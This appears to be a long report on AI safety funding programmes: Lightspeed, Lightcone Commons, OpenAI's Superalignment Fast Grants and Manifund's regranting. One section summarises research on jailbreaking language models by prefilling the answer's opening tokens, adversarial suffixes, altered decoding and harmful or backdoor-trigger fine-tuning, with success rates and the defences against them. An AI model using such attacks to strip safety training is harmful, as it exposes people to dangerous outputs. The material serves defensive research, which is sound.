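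This is called feature absorption, a problem that Chanin and colleagues, including Bloom, had described earlier in 2024. It comes from the penalty on active features, which applies to both "female" and "Lily" if both are active. The SAE can reduce the penalty by building the female part into "Lily" and switching off the general "female" feature. In still larger SAEs, the general feature can disappear, leaving only separate features for individual names.

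Nabeshima's solution was to put the features in order and train the SAE to manage with only the first few, then with more, and finally with all of them. The result is a set of SAEs nested inside each other like Russian dolls, which gave Matryoshka SAEs their name. If *x̂*ₘ is the reconstruction of the model's activations *x* from the first *m* features, training minimises the sum, over several values of *m*, of:

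‖*x* − *x̂*ₘ‖² + the penalty for active features among the first *m*

Each training step used ten values of *m*: the full number of features and nine random smaller ones. An early feature for female words has to cover "Lily" too, because a later feature that could cover it is missing from some of the ten versions. Later features can represent details. Nabeshima reused calculations between the versions, so training took only about 1.5 times as long as for an ordinary SAE.

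In tests with 25,000 features, the Matryoshka SAE had one that matched the original female-words feature with a correlation of 0.98. The closest feature in an ordinary SAE was active only on forms of "she". But the Matryoshka SAE's reconstructions were less accurate, often about as good as those of an ordinary SAE 0.4 times its size. Nabeshima also found that some absorption remained, and later lost confidence in one detail of the method, the reordering of features by importance during training.

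*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka SAEs*, which another team published about a week after Nabeshima's work, presented the same method under the same name. The team said it had worked independently, so researchers would almost certainly have had Matryoshka SAEs without this award. The award may have mattered more to Nabeshima's career than to the method. Each group's results helped confirm the other's, and the second team then joined Nabeshima on a conference paper, *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025).

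### Why there was no second round

In 2023, Habryka expected Lightspeed to hold more rounds and to recruit its own people for quick grants instead of borrowing SFF's, but neither happened. He later said that one of the main obstacles was a lack of funding. Donors were willing to give money for Lightspeed to pass on, but it was hard to find anyone to pay for running it.

Lightspeed had paid five evaluators $20,000 each, and the round took around eight months of Lightcone's staff time, much of it Habryka's own. He thought Lightcone would need about $500,000 a year to continue. Open Philanthropy had told Lightcone that it would fund only its work on LessWrong, and soon stopped funding that too. FTX was also suing Lightcone, which Habryka said did not combine well with handing out millions of dollars.

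Accounts differ on whether Lightspeed was as fast as its name suggested. When it launched, a member of Lightcone's LessWrong team proposed "Quite Fast Grants" as a more accurate name. Habryka later recalled that the round finished roughly on time and that everyone heard within two weeks whether they would get a speculation grant. This is hard to reconcile with Lightspeed's notice of 29 July, which moved the applicants for quick grants into the main round.

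### Lightcone Commons

Habryka returned to grantmaking in July 2026 with a platform based on the software he and others had developed for SFF and Lightspeed. He wrote in *Lightcone Commons* (Habryka, 2026) that he expected to hold a round every three months and that donors would distribute $15 million to $25 million in the first. Tallinn and Moskovitz were among the largest donors, and the LTFF planned to contribute around $2 million. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* that he would be one of the evaluators.

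As in Lightspeed's round, donors decide which evaluators to follow, and they can also choose projects themselves. When several people want to fund the same project, they split the cost in proportion to their budgets. If a donor with $3 million and another with $1 million both want to give a researcher $100,000, the first pays $75,000 and the second $25,000.

The new platform charges fees, which could solve the problem that stopped Lightspeed. On top of each grant, donors normally pay 3% to the platform and 2% to the evaluators whose advice they followed, with discounts for large donors. If donors distributed $20 million and all paid the full 3%, the platform would receive $600,000 from a single round, more than Habryka had thought Lightspeed needed for a year.

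Individuals can apply to Commons without a charitable sponsor, as they could to Lightspeed. Commons also considers applications already sent to Manifund or the LTFF. SFF generally requires applicants to win a speculation grant before they can compete on equal terms, but Commons doesn't. Its version of speculation grants lets a direct grantor pay a project immediately. If that project is recommended for money in the next round, the first part of that money repays the grantor's budget. Habryka's eventual goal is for most successful applicants to receive at least some money within one or two weeks, but he said there would be few direct grants in the first round.

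For everyone else, Commons is slower than Lightspeed was meant to be. Applicants who met the first deadline of 22 August 2026 should get an answer by about 22 October and receive their money a month later. Someone who applied a day after the deadline would normally wait until about 22 January 2027 for one.

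## Who received OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants, and what did they publish?

OpenAI doesn't appear to have published a list of who received its Superalignment Fast Grants, whereas Lightspeed's table gives a short title and an amount for every award. OpenAI's recipients can be identified only from university announcements, acknowledgments in papers, and mentions by other funders. These sources cover five awards, about a tenth of the total.

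### Fifty awards from 2,700 proposals

The University of Virginia, where one of the recipients teaches, reports that OpenAI funded 50 of 2,700 proposals, or 1.9%. The University of Oxford's *Oxford Engineers Secure Prestigious OpenAI Grant for AI research* (2024) gives an acceptance rate below 2%. Both figures probably came from OpenAI, so they don't confirm each other. If they are right, the programme was far more selective than Lightspeed, which funded about one application in six, or the LTFF, which funded more than one in three.

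The terms made a low acceptance rate likely. Grants ran from $100,000 to $2 million, so $10 million could pay for at most 100. Even if every applicant had asked for the minimum, the requests would have totaled $270 million. Divided among 50 grants, the $10 million averages $200,000 each, and at most two can have been for the full $2 million.

Applicants spent a lot of time on proposals that were rejected. Habryka thought a Lightspeed application should take one or two hours. If each of the 2,650 unsuccessful proposals to OpenAI took two hours, together they took about 5,300 hours, or more than two and a half years of full-time work. A professor's proposal for a large grant would have taken much longer than two hours.

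Collin Burns, a member of OpenAI's Superalignment team, offered more than $2 million in prizes in a talk called *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, but the company dropped the prizes and moved the money into the Fast Grants. That was better for researchers without savings, since they would have received a prize only after finishing the work.

OpenAI asked recipients for only a brief email every quarter and expected them to make their results public at the end of the grant. It preferred to pay the computing money in the student fellowships directly to students so that they, rather than their universities, would decide how to use it. It hoped to continue the fellowship beyond the first year if it went well. OpenAI promised all recipients a Slack workspace shared with its researchers and planned to hold office hours.

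If recipients kept to these terms, about 50 sets of results should be public by now. Many are probably in papers that mention OpenAI only in the acknowledgements, so they are easy to miss in a search.

### Five recipients

| Recipient | Where | Subject | How the award is known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yu Meng | University of Virginia | Training models on imperfect data | University announcement |
| Constantin Venhoff | University of Oxford | Mechanistic interpretability | University announcement |
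| Xiangyu Qi and Ashwinee Panda | Princeton University | Making safety training harder to undo | Acknowledgement in a paper |
| A researcher with the initials RS | Stanford University | Not stated | Acknowledgement in a paper |
| Neuronpedia | Outside a university | Platform for interpretability research | Manifund's list of its later backers |

Meng's $200,000 is the only amount on record. Neuronpedia, which Johnny Lin started as a game, is the only one of the five outside a university, and it isn't clear whether OpenAI paid Lin personally or an organisation. Grants to academics are easier to find because universities have press offices and academics usually list their funders, so the true share of independent researchers could be higher than one in five.

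OpenAI had said it particularly wanted people who were new to alignment, but Qi and Panda had already published a paper together in 2023 on using images to break the safety training of AI models. Qi had also led another on how customising a model can remove that training. Lin had been building Neuronpedia since the summer of 2023. Meng and Venhoff may have been newcomers, but neither university says so.

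Venhoff's award fits OpenAI's hope of backing students directly, because his own research agenda formed the core of the proposal and the grant pays for him to pursue it in his doctorate. He plans to study how language models reason internally. The formal lead is Philip Torr, a professor of computer vision and machine learning whose group was already working on AI safety.

### Can a model outgrow its teacher?

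The first research direction on OpenAI's list was weak-to-strong generalisation, the study of whether a strong model can learn to do better than the weaker supervisor training it. Developers currently rely on people to judge a model's answers during training, and OpenAI feared that people could not do this reliably if, for example, a superhuman model wrote a million lines of complicated code.

Researchers had no superhuman model to experiment on in 2023, so Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, used a small model in place of the human supervisor and a large one in place of the superhuman system. Their experiment had three steps:

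1. They trained the small model on a task using correct answers, then had it answer new questions. Some of its answers were wrong.
2. They trained the large model on the small model's answers, including the wrong ones.
3. They trained another copy of the large model on correct answers, to see how well it could do with a perfect teacher.

They then worked out how much of the gap between the small model and the perfectly taught large one the student had closed:

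performance gap recovered = (student − weak teacher) / (perfectly taught model − weak teacher)

If the teacher scores 60%, the student 75% and the perfectly taught model 80%, the student has recovered 15 points of the 20-point gap, or 0.75. A student that copied its teacher exactly would get 0.

OpenAI's *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), a summary for general readers, reports that GPT-4 performed close to the level of GPT-3.5 when its teacher was only about as good as GPT-2, and that it solved some hard problems the teacher had got wrong.

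Burns and colleagues think this works because a large model has already learned a lot about the task before the weak teacher trains it, so it picks up the right way to do the task more easily than the teacher's particular mistakes. In some experiments, though, the large model eventually began to learn the mistakes as well, and its real performance fell.

The method succeeded on language tasks and chess puzzles but worked much less well on reward modelling, in which a model learns to predict which answers people prefer. That limitation matters because predicting people's preferences is close to what developers need a weak supervisor for.

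EleutherAI, a nonprofit that does research on openly available models, repeated the experiment on 25 sets of language tasks, with a teacher of 0.5 billion parameters and a student of 8 billion. The student beat its teacher on 21 of the sets. All the models did almost perfectly on the other four, so there was no gap to recover.

EleutherAI then tried to widen the student's lead and mostly failed. It had a trained student correct its own training data, then trained a fresh copy on the corrections. It also tried discarding the answers that looked most doubtful based on the student's internal activity, but neither method helped consistently.

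The most promising change was one that Burns and colleagues had used themselves. It replaces each answer from the teacher with a mixture:

new target = ½ × teacher's answer + ½ × student's own answer, rounded to 0 or 1

If the teacher puts the chance that a statement is true at 30% and the student leans towards true, the target becomes 65%. The student is therefore penalised less for keeping its own answer. This method did better than ordinary training on 16 of the 21 datasets, but the average improvement was too small and uneven to rule out chance (*p* = 0.135). Burns and colleagues had found a much larger benefit in bigger models, so EleutherAI's test is inconclusive.

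EleutherAI's more serious reservation is that people supervising a superhuman system couldn't check the result in the same way. Researchers could tell that the student had beaten its teacher because they had the correct answers. Supervisors of a superhuman system wouldn't have those answers, so they would need something better than their own judgement to tell whether it had learned the intended task or learned to reproduce their mistakes.

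OpenAI staff did the original study, and EleutherAI doesn't credit a grant for its follow-up. Of the identified awards, Meng's is closest to the subject. He planned to study how models can learn from incomplete, ambiguous or inconsistently labelled data, and how training should change as human knowledge changes. He also wanted to compare human-written training data with AI-generated data. The university announced his plans before the project began, so it had no results to report.

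### Safety training that wears off after a few words

OpenAI's list also included adversarial robustness, which means making models behave well even when someone is trying to make them misbehave. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024), which acknowledges OpenAI's support for Qi and Panda, falls under this topic. Qi, Panda and colleagues argue that safety training mainly changes how a model begins its answer. A model that starts with a refusal normally keeps refusing, but if something gets it past the first few tokens of a harmful answer, there is much less to stop it from finishing.

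The probability of a harmful answer is the product of two others:

P(harmful answer) = P(harmful opening) × P(harmful continuation, given that opening)

Suppose training cuts the chance that a model starts a harmful answer to 1 in 1,000, but once it has started, it still continues 99% of the time. The model then gives a harmful answer about once in 1,000 attempts, so it looks safe in an ordinary test. But anyone who can write the start of the answer for the model will get a harmful answer about 99% of the time.

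Qi and colleagues tested this on Llama-2-7B-Chat, a fairly small model that Meta had already trained to refuse harmful requests. They collected 256 harmful requests, each with a harmful answer and a refusal. Half the time, they trained the model to refuse immediately, as usual. The other half, they put between 1 and 100 tokens of the harmful answer before the refusal, so the model learned to break off and refuse partway through. The resulting texts are unlike anything a person would write, which may be why ordinary safety training doesn't include them.

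They mixed in ordinary requests with the model's original answers, to keep it from becoming less useful, and gave these four times as much weight as the safety examples:

0.2 × error on refusals + 0.8 × error on ordinary answers

The table shows how often several known attacks succeeded before and after this extra training. An attack counted as successful only if GPT-4 gave the answer the highest score on a five-point harmfulness scale. Where Qi and colleagues used two sets of test questions, the table gives both results.

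| Attack | Original model | After extra training |
|---|---|---|
| Supplying the first 5 tokens of the answer | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Supplying the first 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Adding text that a program has optimised to defeat refusals | 36.5%, 65.6% | 18.4%, 19.0% |
| Changing how the model picks its next token | 54.9%, 84.3% | 11.3%, 1.0% |

The extra training helped against all three kinds of attack, including the two it didn't imitate. The success rate fell most, from 84.3% to 1.0%, for attacks that change how the model picks its next token. Attacks using optimised text still worked nearly one time in five, so shallow safety training explains only part of the problem. The retrained model was only slightly less useful. In a standard comparison with an older OpenAI model, its answers won 49.5% of the time, down from 51.8% before the extra training.

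The second half of the paper covers fine-tuning, in which a customer trains a finished model further on their own data. Some AI companies sell this as a service. Fine-tuning can remove a model's safety training, sometimes without the customer intending it.

Qi and colleagues' remedy is to limit how far fine-tuning can move the model's first few tokens. For each token in the customer's data, let *r* be the probability the model now gives that token divided by the probability it gave before fine-tuning. Their method multiplies the usual training adjustment by:

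*w* = 2 / (1 + *r*^β)

At the start *r* is 1, so *w* is 1 and training proceeds normally. As the token becomes more likely, *w* shrinks, and it shrinks faster if β is large. Qi and colleagues set β to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the second to fifth, and 0.1 for the rest. Once a token has become ten times as likely as it was, *w* is about 0.02 if β is 2, which almost stops further change, and about 0.89 if β is 0.1, which hardly slows it.

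The next table shows how often Llama-2 gave harmful answers after each kind of fine-tuning.

| Data used for fine-tuning | Before | Ordinary fine-tuning | With the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 1.5% | 88.9% | 4.6% |
| Examples that teach total obedience | 0% | 79.5% | 8.1% |
| Examples with a hidden trigger (tested with the trigger) | 1.7% | 90.9% | 10.9% |
| Summaries of conversations | 1.5% | 23.4% | 3.2% |
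| School maths problems | 1.5% | 3.3% | 2.0% |

The conversation summaries are the most worrying case, because a customer could accidentally undo much of the model's safety training. The risk seems to depend on the model, however. Fine-tuning on harmless data barely increased the number of harmful answers from Google's Gemma, which Qi and colleagues also tested.

Qi and colleagues describe the limited method as about as useful to customers as ordinary fine-tuning, which is true for most of their tests but not all. On the maths problems, ordinary fine-tuning raised Llama-2's score from 25.5% to 41.7%, while the limited method raised it only to 37.4%, so the customer would lose about a quarter of the benefit. The limit also protects only models that a company fine-tunes on its own computers, because someone who downloads a model like Llama-2 can use any training method. Qi and colleagues call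 both remedies initial steps and expect that attackers may find ways around them.

The paper appeared in 2025 at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, and *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026), a paper on models that reason at length before they answer, cites it. The ICLR paper is the strongest work clearly tied to a Fast Grant, but the grant can't have paid for much of it. OpenAI had promised its decisions only by mid-March 2024, and Qi, Panda and colleagues released the paper that June. Qi also had a Princeton fellowship, and Princeton and the Center for AI Safety provided the computing.

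The Stanford award has an even looser connection to its paper. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) acknowledges that RS, one of its many contributors, had a Superalignment grant and support from Stanford Data Science. Other contributors had funding from Open Philanthropy, Google and public research funders. Governance was not among the subjects OpenAI had listed, and the paper came out only about four months after OpenAI had promised to make its decisions. The grant probably supported RS's research in general rather than this paper.

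### After the Superalignment team

OpenAI announced the Superalignment team in mid-2023 and promised it 20% of the company's computing power over four years. The company dissolved the team in May 2024, about two months after grant applicants were due to hear back. The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship* (2026) reports that this happened after the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left the company. Both had helped launch the grants. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

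There is no public sign that OpenAI withdrew any grants as a result. When the University of Oxford announced its award in November 2024, six months later, it still expected the money to fund Venhoff's work, but didn't say whether any had arrived. Recipients were more likely to lose contact with OpenAI's researchers than to lose funding, because the people best placed to answer questions on Slack or hold office hours had left or changed jobs. None of the five recipients seems to have said publicly what happened. Newcomers would have lost the most, because they had fewer colleagues in the field to ask for help.

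OpenAI has since paid for outside safety research in two other ways. One was a $7.5 million grant to the Alignment Project, a fund that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) created in 2025. OpenAI said that no single organisation could ensure that advanced AI is safe, and that it wanted to support ideas researchers could pursue outside the leading companies. The grant is three quarters of what OpenAI and Schmidt offered together in 2023, and this time AISI runs the selection.

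According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the fund had £27 million, of which £5.6 million came from OpenAI. More than 800 people or teams applied to its first round. The institute's staff shortlisted 101 and helped them improve their plans and budgets, and then outside experts and a moderation board reviewed the full proposals. Sixty received money, and the institute published their names. The success rate was about 7%, roughly four times that of the Fast Grants. The average award was about £450,000 and the maximum was £1 million.

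The Alignment Project may have done better at bringing in people from other fields. It gave an award to the economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT, who study how rules and incentives affect behaviour and will apply this to controlling AI systems. It gave another to LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. But these are established figures, and an applicant without an institution would have competed with applicants from 466 institutions.

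The OpenAI Safety Fellowship, which the company announced on 6 April 2026, is closer to what an independent researcher might need. It provides a monthly stipend, computing and a mentor from OpenAI's staff, and the company says it cares more about research ability than credentials (OpenAI, 2026). Fellows can work remotely or share an office in Berkeley with other fellows. They must produce substantial work, such as a paper or dataset, between 14 September 2026 and 5 February 2027.

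The Next Web notes that the announcement came hours after a *New Yorker* investigation into how OpenAI had closed its safety teams. OpenAI had dissolved another safety team, which prepared for highly capable AI, in October 2024, and disbanded Superalignment's successor in February 2026. Fellows can use OpenAI's models through its ordinary paid service but can't access its internal systems, so they can't do much of the work those teams could have done.

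The new programme is also slower. OpenAI allowed itself 12 weeks to answer applicants, from the 3 May application deadline to 25 July, compared with the four weeks it promised in 2023.

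## Did independent regrantors find projects that other funders would have missed?

A foundation's staff know a limited number of people, so they will miss some good projects that experts hear about from colleagues and students. The argument for regranting is that these experts should have their own budgets to grant. If each decides alone, they can fund risky projects that a committee would reject, and if they fund a project early, their names and reasons may persuade larger funders to follow. *The Future Fund's Regranting Program* (FTX Future Fund, 2022) began from the premise that "Large funders aren't always aware of the best opportunities." Manifund added in 2025 that regrantors can offer money to people who haven't applied.

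### What regrantors knew

The Future Fund had already tried this on a much larger scale. By mid-June 2022, its regrantors had made 168 grants and investments worth about $31 million. In an update that month, the fund said it would not otherwise have known about most of them. It also thought it would have been happy to make about 80% of them, by value, without deferring much to the regrantor. This suggests that its regrantors mostly found projects the staff hadn't noticed rather than ones they would have rejected.

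But 11 grants of $500,000 or more made up about $23 million of the total, while 110 grants under $50,000 came to only $2 million. The staff could have disliked every small grant and still reported 80%. They were also judging their own programme after less than four months.

At Manifund, regrantors who had mentored their grantees had the most useful private knowledge. Hubinger had mentored Hoogland, and Gleave had mentored Farrugia-Roberts and was still working with him, according to Manifund. Both regrantors had seen how these people worked, which an application can't show. But Hoogland's team was already applying elsewhere, so other funders could have found the project without Hubinger.

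A biosecurity grant is a better example of discovery. Becker told Gavriel Kleinwaks, the only regrantor who specialised in biosecurity, about a team preparing a proposal to the British government, due in October. Kleinwaks gave the team $41,700, most of her budget.

Becker found that his large professional network, which he had expected to be his main advantage, was largely unimportant in the second half of 2023 (he mistakenly wrote 2022). He had made eight grants totalling about $51,000. Only one, $10,000 for Greg Sadler's organisation GAP, came from asking his contacts for recommendations, and the person who recommended Sadler had once made a regrant to him. Only the grant to Long came from private knowledge that Becker would have had anyway.

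He offered several guesses about why. He had met few people in person that year, and his contacts weren't in the habit of looking for things to fund. His budget was also too small for the kind of idea a good network produces, such as that a particular person should start a particular organisation.

Becker had more success in getting people to seek funding. He says he was the reason Long, Zhonghao He and Alexa Pan sought any at all. Their three grants totaled $10,450, a fifth of what he gave away. This is the best evidence from 2023 that regrantors reached people whom other funders would have missed, since a fund that relies on applications can't consider someone who never applies.

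Regrantors' private knowledge is more useful if they know different people. When Manifund announced the programme, one reader objected that its regrantors came from similar networks and none seemed to come from Africa or Latin America. A regrantor replied that he lived in Latin America, but that this had basically no effect on what he funded. In the same discussion, Weinberg admitted that the group was very centred on the San Francisco Bay Area and had little British representation.

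Manifund acknowledges that it still needs more regrantors with interesting networks. Its *Who we'd like as regrantors* (2026) names 34 people, several of whom have received its grants, but lists only one in the category for people with such networks.

Regrantors found some good projects without private contacts. Chen spent half of his budget on proposals from Manifund's open call, including Neuronpedia. The LTFF also had an open call, so Manifund's advantage here was having a regrantor who was willing to risk funding an unfinished idea.

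### Did regrantors take more risks?

Much of Manifund's money in 2023 went to recipients that other funders knew well. Becker pointed out that more than 30% went to MATS, Apollo and the LTFF, and he didn't think any of them particularly benefited from regranting. MATS and Apollo alone received about 26% of the $2.01 million in grants. The share rises to 46% with the $400,000 for Perez's collaborators, whose earlier work Open Philanthropy had funded.

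The LTFF is the oddest recipient, because regranting was supposed to be an alternative to committees like it. A commenter blamed Open Philanthropy's matching offer for this funding, and Becker agreed. Any one regrantor could reasonably find the offer attractive, but it left a committee to allocate money that individual regrantors were meant to allocate.

The Future Fund had tried to discourage regrants to organisations that effective altruist funders already routinely supported, warning regrantors that it was less likely to approve them. Manifund's launch announcement explicitly allowed regrants to existing charities.

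Becker was more adventurous with his own budget. He looked for projects that might be too small, too politically awkward or too obscure for other funders. He gave $2,500 to Holly Elmore, who was organising for a moratorium on the most advanced AI. He also funded GAP and ALERT, a project run by another regrantor, Nuño Sempere. He thought Open Philanthropy had "sort of" passed on both, though he said it was complicated. These grants come closest in his record to one person overruling a large funder. When he thought more expert grantmakers could easily judge a project, as with Lawrence Chan's research, he left it to them, and they funded Chan's work.

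A regrantor who decides alone also takes all the blame for a bad grant. Becker wrote that he examined his reasoning more carefully than he did for his private donations, partly because he didn't want to look dumb in front of his professional peers. That probably made him a better grantmaker, but the same worry could push another regrantor towards less risky grants.

Manifund thought almost all its 2023 grants met at least one of three conditions: someone with special knowledge had assessed the grant, the project would otherwise have been funded too late or not at all, or the grant was obviously good and of the kind the LTFF would make. By including the last condition, Manifund acknowledged that regrantors sometimes made grants a committee would have made anyway.

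### Did early grants bring in other funders?

The best-documented case is from 2024. Gavin Leech wanted to update a survey of AI safety research that he had co-written the year before, and asked for $8,000 for a basic version or up to $17,000 for a fuller one. Two regrantors, Neel Nanda and Ryan Kidd, quickly gave $9,000. According to Richardson, Matt Putz of Open Philanthropy then learned of the project from a Manifund post on the EA Forum, and Open Philanthropy added $5,000. Other donors gave $12,000.

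In this case, the regrant's publicity clearly brought in a large funder, Open Philanthropy, but for a small sum. By Richardson's figures, Open Philanthropy paid less than a fifth of the total, although Manifund later wrote that it had funded "the rest". Open Philanthropy also turned down a polished version for policymakers.

Hubinger's endorsement of Timaeus, Hoogland's team, first brought in Weinberg and Kidd, who added money from their own budgets. Their money helped the team, but it came from the same programme and would otherwise have gone to a different regrant.

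Manifund had also hoped that good regrants would persuade donors to add to regrantors' budgets, but that barely happened. Individual donors preferred to pick projects themselves, and Becker saw only one person, Cullen O'Keefe, give money to regrantors to distribute.

Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where* (2026) contrasts this with venture capital, where investors race to back a promising company early because they own part of it and profit if others invest later. A donor gets no such stake, so they lose nothing by waiting for someone else to pay and may save money. Manifund would like early donors who choose well to gain influence over future grants, but it says this link is still too weak.

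### Busy experts

Manifund's figures for 2023 show that the regrantors with small budgets were more active for the money they had.

| | Large budgets | Small budgets |
|---|---|---|
| Regrantors | 5 | 11 |
| Shared pool | $1.4 million | $400,000 |
| Grants initiated | 5 | 11 |
| Grants supported | 15 | 41 |
| Manifund's own rating | 7/10 | 8/10 |

Regrantors in both groups initiated one grant each on average, although the large regrantors had nearly eight times as much money each. The large regrantors also discussed projects less with other regrantors. Most of them, though not Hubinger, were too busy to look for projects, which led to the December rush and the two refused grants. A former LTFF grantmaker had warned at the launch that regrantors might not spend their budgets. The Future Fund had this problem in 2022, when more than half of its regrantors had made no grants by June.

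Becker's estimate of his own time helps explain this. He thought a process like his would take about 59 hours, or a little over seven hours per grant. At the same rate, a regrantor would need around 460 hours to give away $400,000, which is nearly three months of unpaid full-time work. A busy expert with that much money will naturally prefer to make a few large grants to people they already know.

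Large grants could still be good. Regrantors with large budgets provided Timaeus's first $100,000 and funded the WMDP benchmark. D thought in September that the regrants were somewhat better than expected. Manifund now wants most of the same experts back. It says even quite busy people can be great regrantors if their work exposes them to good opportunities.

### Three good fits and three poor ones

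In 2025, Richardson reviewed three regrants he liked and three he thought were poor fits for the programme. He had recently joined Manifund and described his views as low-confidence.

| Recipient | Amount | Regrantors | Richardson's main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timaeus | $143,200 | Hubinger and three others | First money for a new research idea |
| ChinaTalk | $37,000 | Becker, Hubinger | Others were reluctant to fund work on China |
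| Leech's 2024 survey | $9,000 | Nanda, Kidd | Small, quick and attracted other donors |
| Epoch AI | $200,000 | Aschenbrenner | Large, confidential and for a well-funded organisation |
| AI Safety & Society | $250,000 | Hendrycks | The regrantor was leading the project |
| SaferAI | $100,000 | Gleave | Other funders, and possibly too much growth |

Chen added that he didn't think the last three grants were bad, and that some of the recipients deserved much more money. But he thought regranting should work like an early investment in people whom others undervalue, and that these grants instead topped up organisations that donors could already judge for themselves.

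Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, wanted to pilot a new test of advanced models. It kept the details confidential, so other donors could learn little from the regrant. Aschenbrenner noted that Epoch's existing money wasn't for this project, and Richardson wondered if that meant Epoch and its funders thought less of it. That inference seems weak, because the project may have been new. Richardson also worried that AI companies could use such tests to train more capable models. OpenAI had commissioned FrontierMath, an earlier Epoch test, and had access to most of its questions.

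SaferAI rates how well AI companies manage risk. Richardson thought its leaders might be too inexperienced to expand so quickly, a concern that Gleave and SaferAI had also raised. But Gleave stood by his grant. He said that SaferAI was one of very few policy groups to have had any influence in the EU, and the only one he could think of in France. It also couldn't take money from Open Philanthropy. This is a strong defence of the grant, because regranting is supposed to help good projects that can't use the largest funder.

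Chen saw four warning signs in the poor fits:

- The grant was for $100,000 or more.
- The recipient was an established organisation with plenty of money.
- Only one regrantor had backed it.
- That regrantor was extremely busy.

Aschenbrenner's $400,000 for Perez's group seems to show all four signs. The WMDP grant shows only three, since its recipients were students, yet it produced a test widely used by researchers. Chen didn't intend the signs as firm rules. He pointed out that most regrants have only one backer, and that an established organisation can sometimes make better use of another dollar than a new one. He also admitted that well-known regrantors help Manifund raise money, even if they are too busy to make many grants.

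### Conflicts of interest

Hendrycks's $250,000 went to his own organisation, the Center for AI Safety, for a publication that launched as AI Frontiers with Hendrycks as editor-in-chief. Richardson was impressed by its early articles but questioned funding it from a regranting budget. Donors can give to Hendrycks's organisation directly, so a donor who gives him a regranting budget is presumably also paying for his ability to find good work by other people.

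Hendrycks replied that WMDP would be a fairer test than AI Frontiers, a publication that was then two weeks old. This doesn't answer the objection, which would apply even if AI Frontiers turned out to be excellent.

Other conflicts of interest were less direct. Tristan Hume, who worked at Anthropic, gave $150,000 to MATS, partly because the people it attracted impressed him. Manifund praised MATS by noting that Hume and Hubinger, also at Anthropic, were "willing to pay for the talent that MATS brings to their company and field." But the two regrantors were paying with D's money, and their employer stood to benefit. MATS also trains people for other employers, so the grant was not only in Anthropic's interest.

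Manifund asks regrantors to disclose any romantic, professional, financial, housemate or family relationship with a recipient. Becker found the grant to Long, his former housemate, through that relationship, which he disclosed. He also had a conflict of interest with the biosecurity project, but he recommended that one to Kleinwaks instead of funding it himself.

Banning regrantors from funding people they know would therefore remove much of the private knowledge that regranting depends on. Banning them from funding their own organisations would do much less harm, because donors can already find those organisations and give to them directly. Richardson wouldn't ban these grants either, but thinks they deserve extra scepticism.

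### How much can one regrantor give away well?

Becker expected a regrantor's grants to get worse faster than a central fund's, because each regrantor hears about fewer projects. The first few grants can therefore make the approach look better than it is. He thought his own returns had fallen sharply after about $10,000. The grant to Long was by far his best, and he had known from the first day that he wanted to make it. After that, he said, anyone backing him was betting on his taste rather than his private information.

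Chen disagreed. He thought most regrantors with $50,000 budgets could use $200,000 to $500,000 a year well, and that Manifund could add more regrantors. Abramovitch was confident he could give away more than $500,000 a year. He said that with more money, regrantors could pay for whole projects instead of putting in $1,000 or $2,000 and hoping others would join.

Becker didn't think he had run out of good projects either. He had passed up grants of over $50,000 each that totaled more than $200,000, and would gladly have given another $150,000 to projects he had already funded. But he doubted that other regrantors could use $200,000 to $500,000 a year well, and he cited the money that went to MATS, Apollo and the LTFF as a bad sign.

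More recently, Manifund has argued that many people's first $100,000 in grants will be better spent than a professional grantmaker's last $100,000. Becker's experience fits that claim, but the claim supports adding regrantors rather than giving each of them a larger budget. In 2026, Manifund said that if it raised $2 million, it would like to give each of its 34 preferred regrantors $50,000. Budgets of that size suit small grants to individuals, but they don't solve Becker's problem that $50,000 is too little to start an organisation, unless several regrantors pool their money.

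### Who received regrants in 2025–26?

Manifund lists 146 regrants from April 2025 to June 2026, worth about $2 million. Just under half were for $5,000 or less, but these made up about 9% of the money. Ten grants of $50,000 or more made up 43%, and all went to organisations, teams or group programmes.

Judging by their titles, 13 regrants clearly went to individuals, for career changes, a few months of full-time work, experiments with models, or travel to conferences. They total about $117,000, or 6% of the money. Counting every AI safety research project not listed under an organisation's name would raise the share to just under a fifth, though some of those projects probably had teams. Becker made the two largest of the 13 grants, $38,000 for career support and $32,000 for someone moving into AI safety.

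The largest recipient was Forethought, which studies how society should prepare for superintelligent AI. It received $365,000 from five regrantors, including $200,000 from Nanda, who had asked it to apply. Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind Lightspeed Grants, received $135,000. Two of its four backers said it had trouble getting money from the usual sources, so regrantors can fill funding gaps even for established organisations.

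Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo, gave Lightcone $25,000, about half of his remaining budget. He acknowledged that he had wanted to use the money for individuals who study scheming.

Regrantors did not repeat the year-end rush. They gave about a tenth of the money in December 2025 and about 2% in June 2026, the last month on the list. They also found at least one group far from the Bay Area. Lyptus Research, a new AI safety group in Sydney, received $150,000 in April 2026, all from Becker.

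## How much of what followed can be credited to the grants?

A regrantor can find a good project before anyone else and still change very little, if another funder would have paid for it a few months later. To judge what a grant achieved, an outsider would want to know which grants produced nothing, who else funded the same work, and what happened to the applicants who were turned down. The programmes publish some information about failed grants and other funders, but almost nothing about rejected applicants.

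### What each programme discloses

The table compares the three programmes with the LTFF, whose payout report covers January 2022 to April 2023.

| | Manifund | Lightspeed | OpenAI | LTFF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 150 open-call projects in 2023, with their proposals | About 600, number only | 2,700, according to a university | Acceptance rate and monthly averages |
| Recipients | All named | 95 awards, many under a surname | No list found | Most of 327 grantees |
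| Amounts | Every grant | Every award | $10 million in total | Every listed grant |
| Reasons | A public note from the regrantor | None found | None found | Longer notes on 15 grants |
| Final reports | On the project page, if the recipient writes one | None found | None found | None, but a few later comments |

Manifund discloses by far the most, and anyone can read its unfunded proposals as well as funded ones. But if a regrantor talks to a researcher privately and decides against a grant, nobody outside learns of it.

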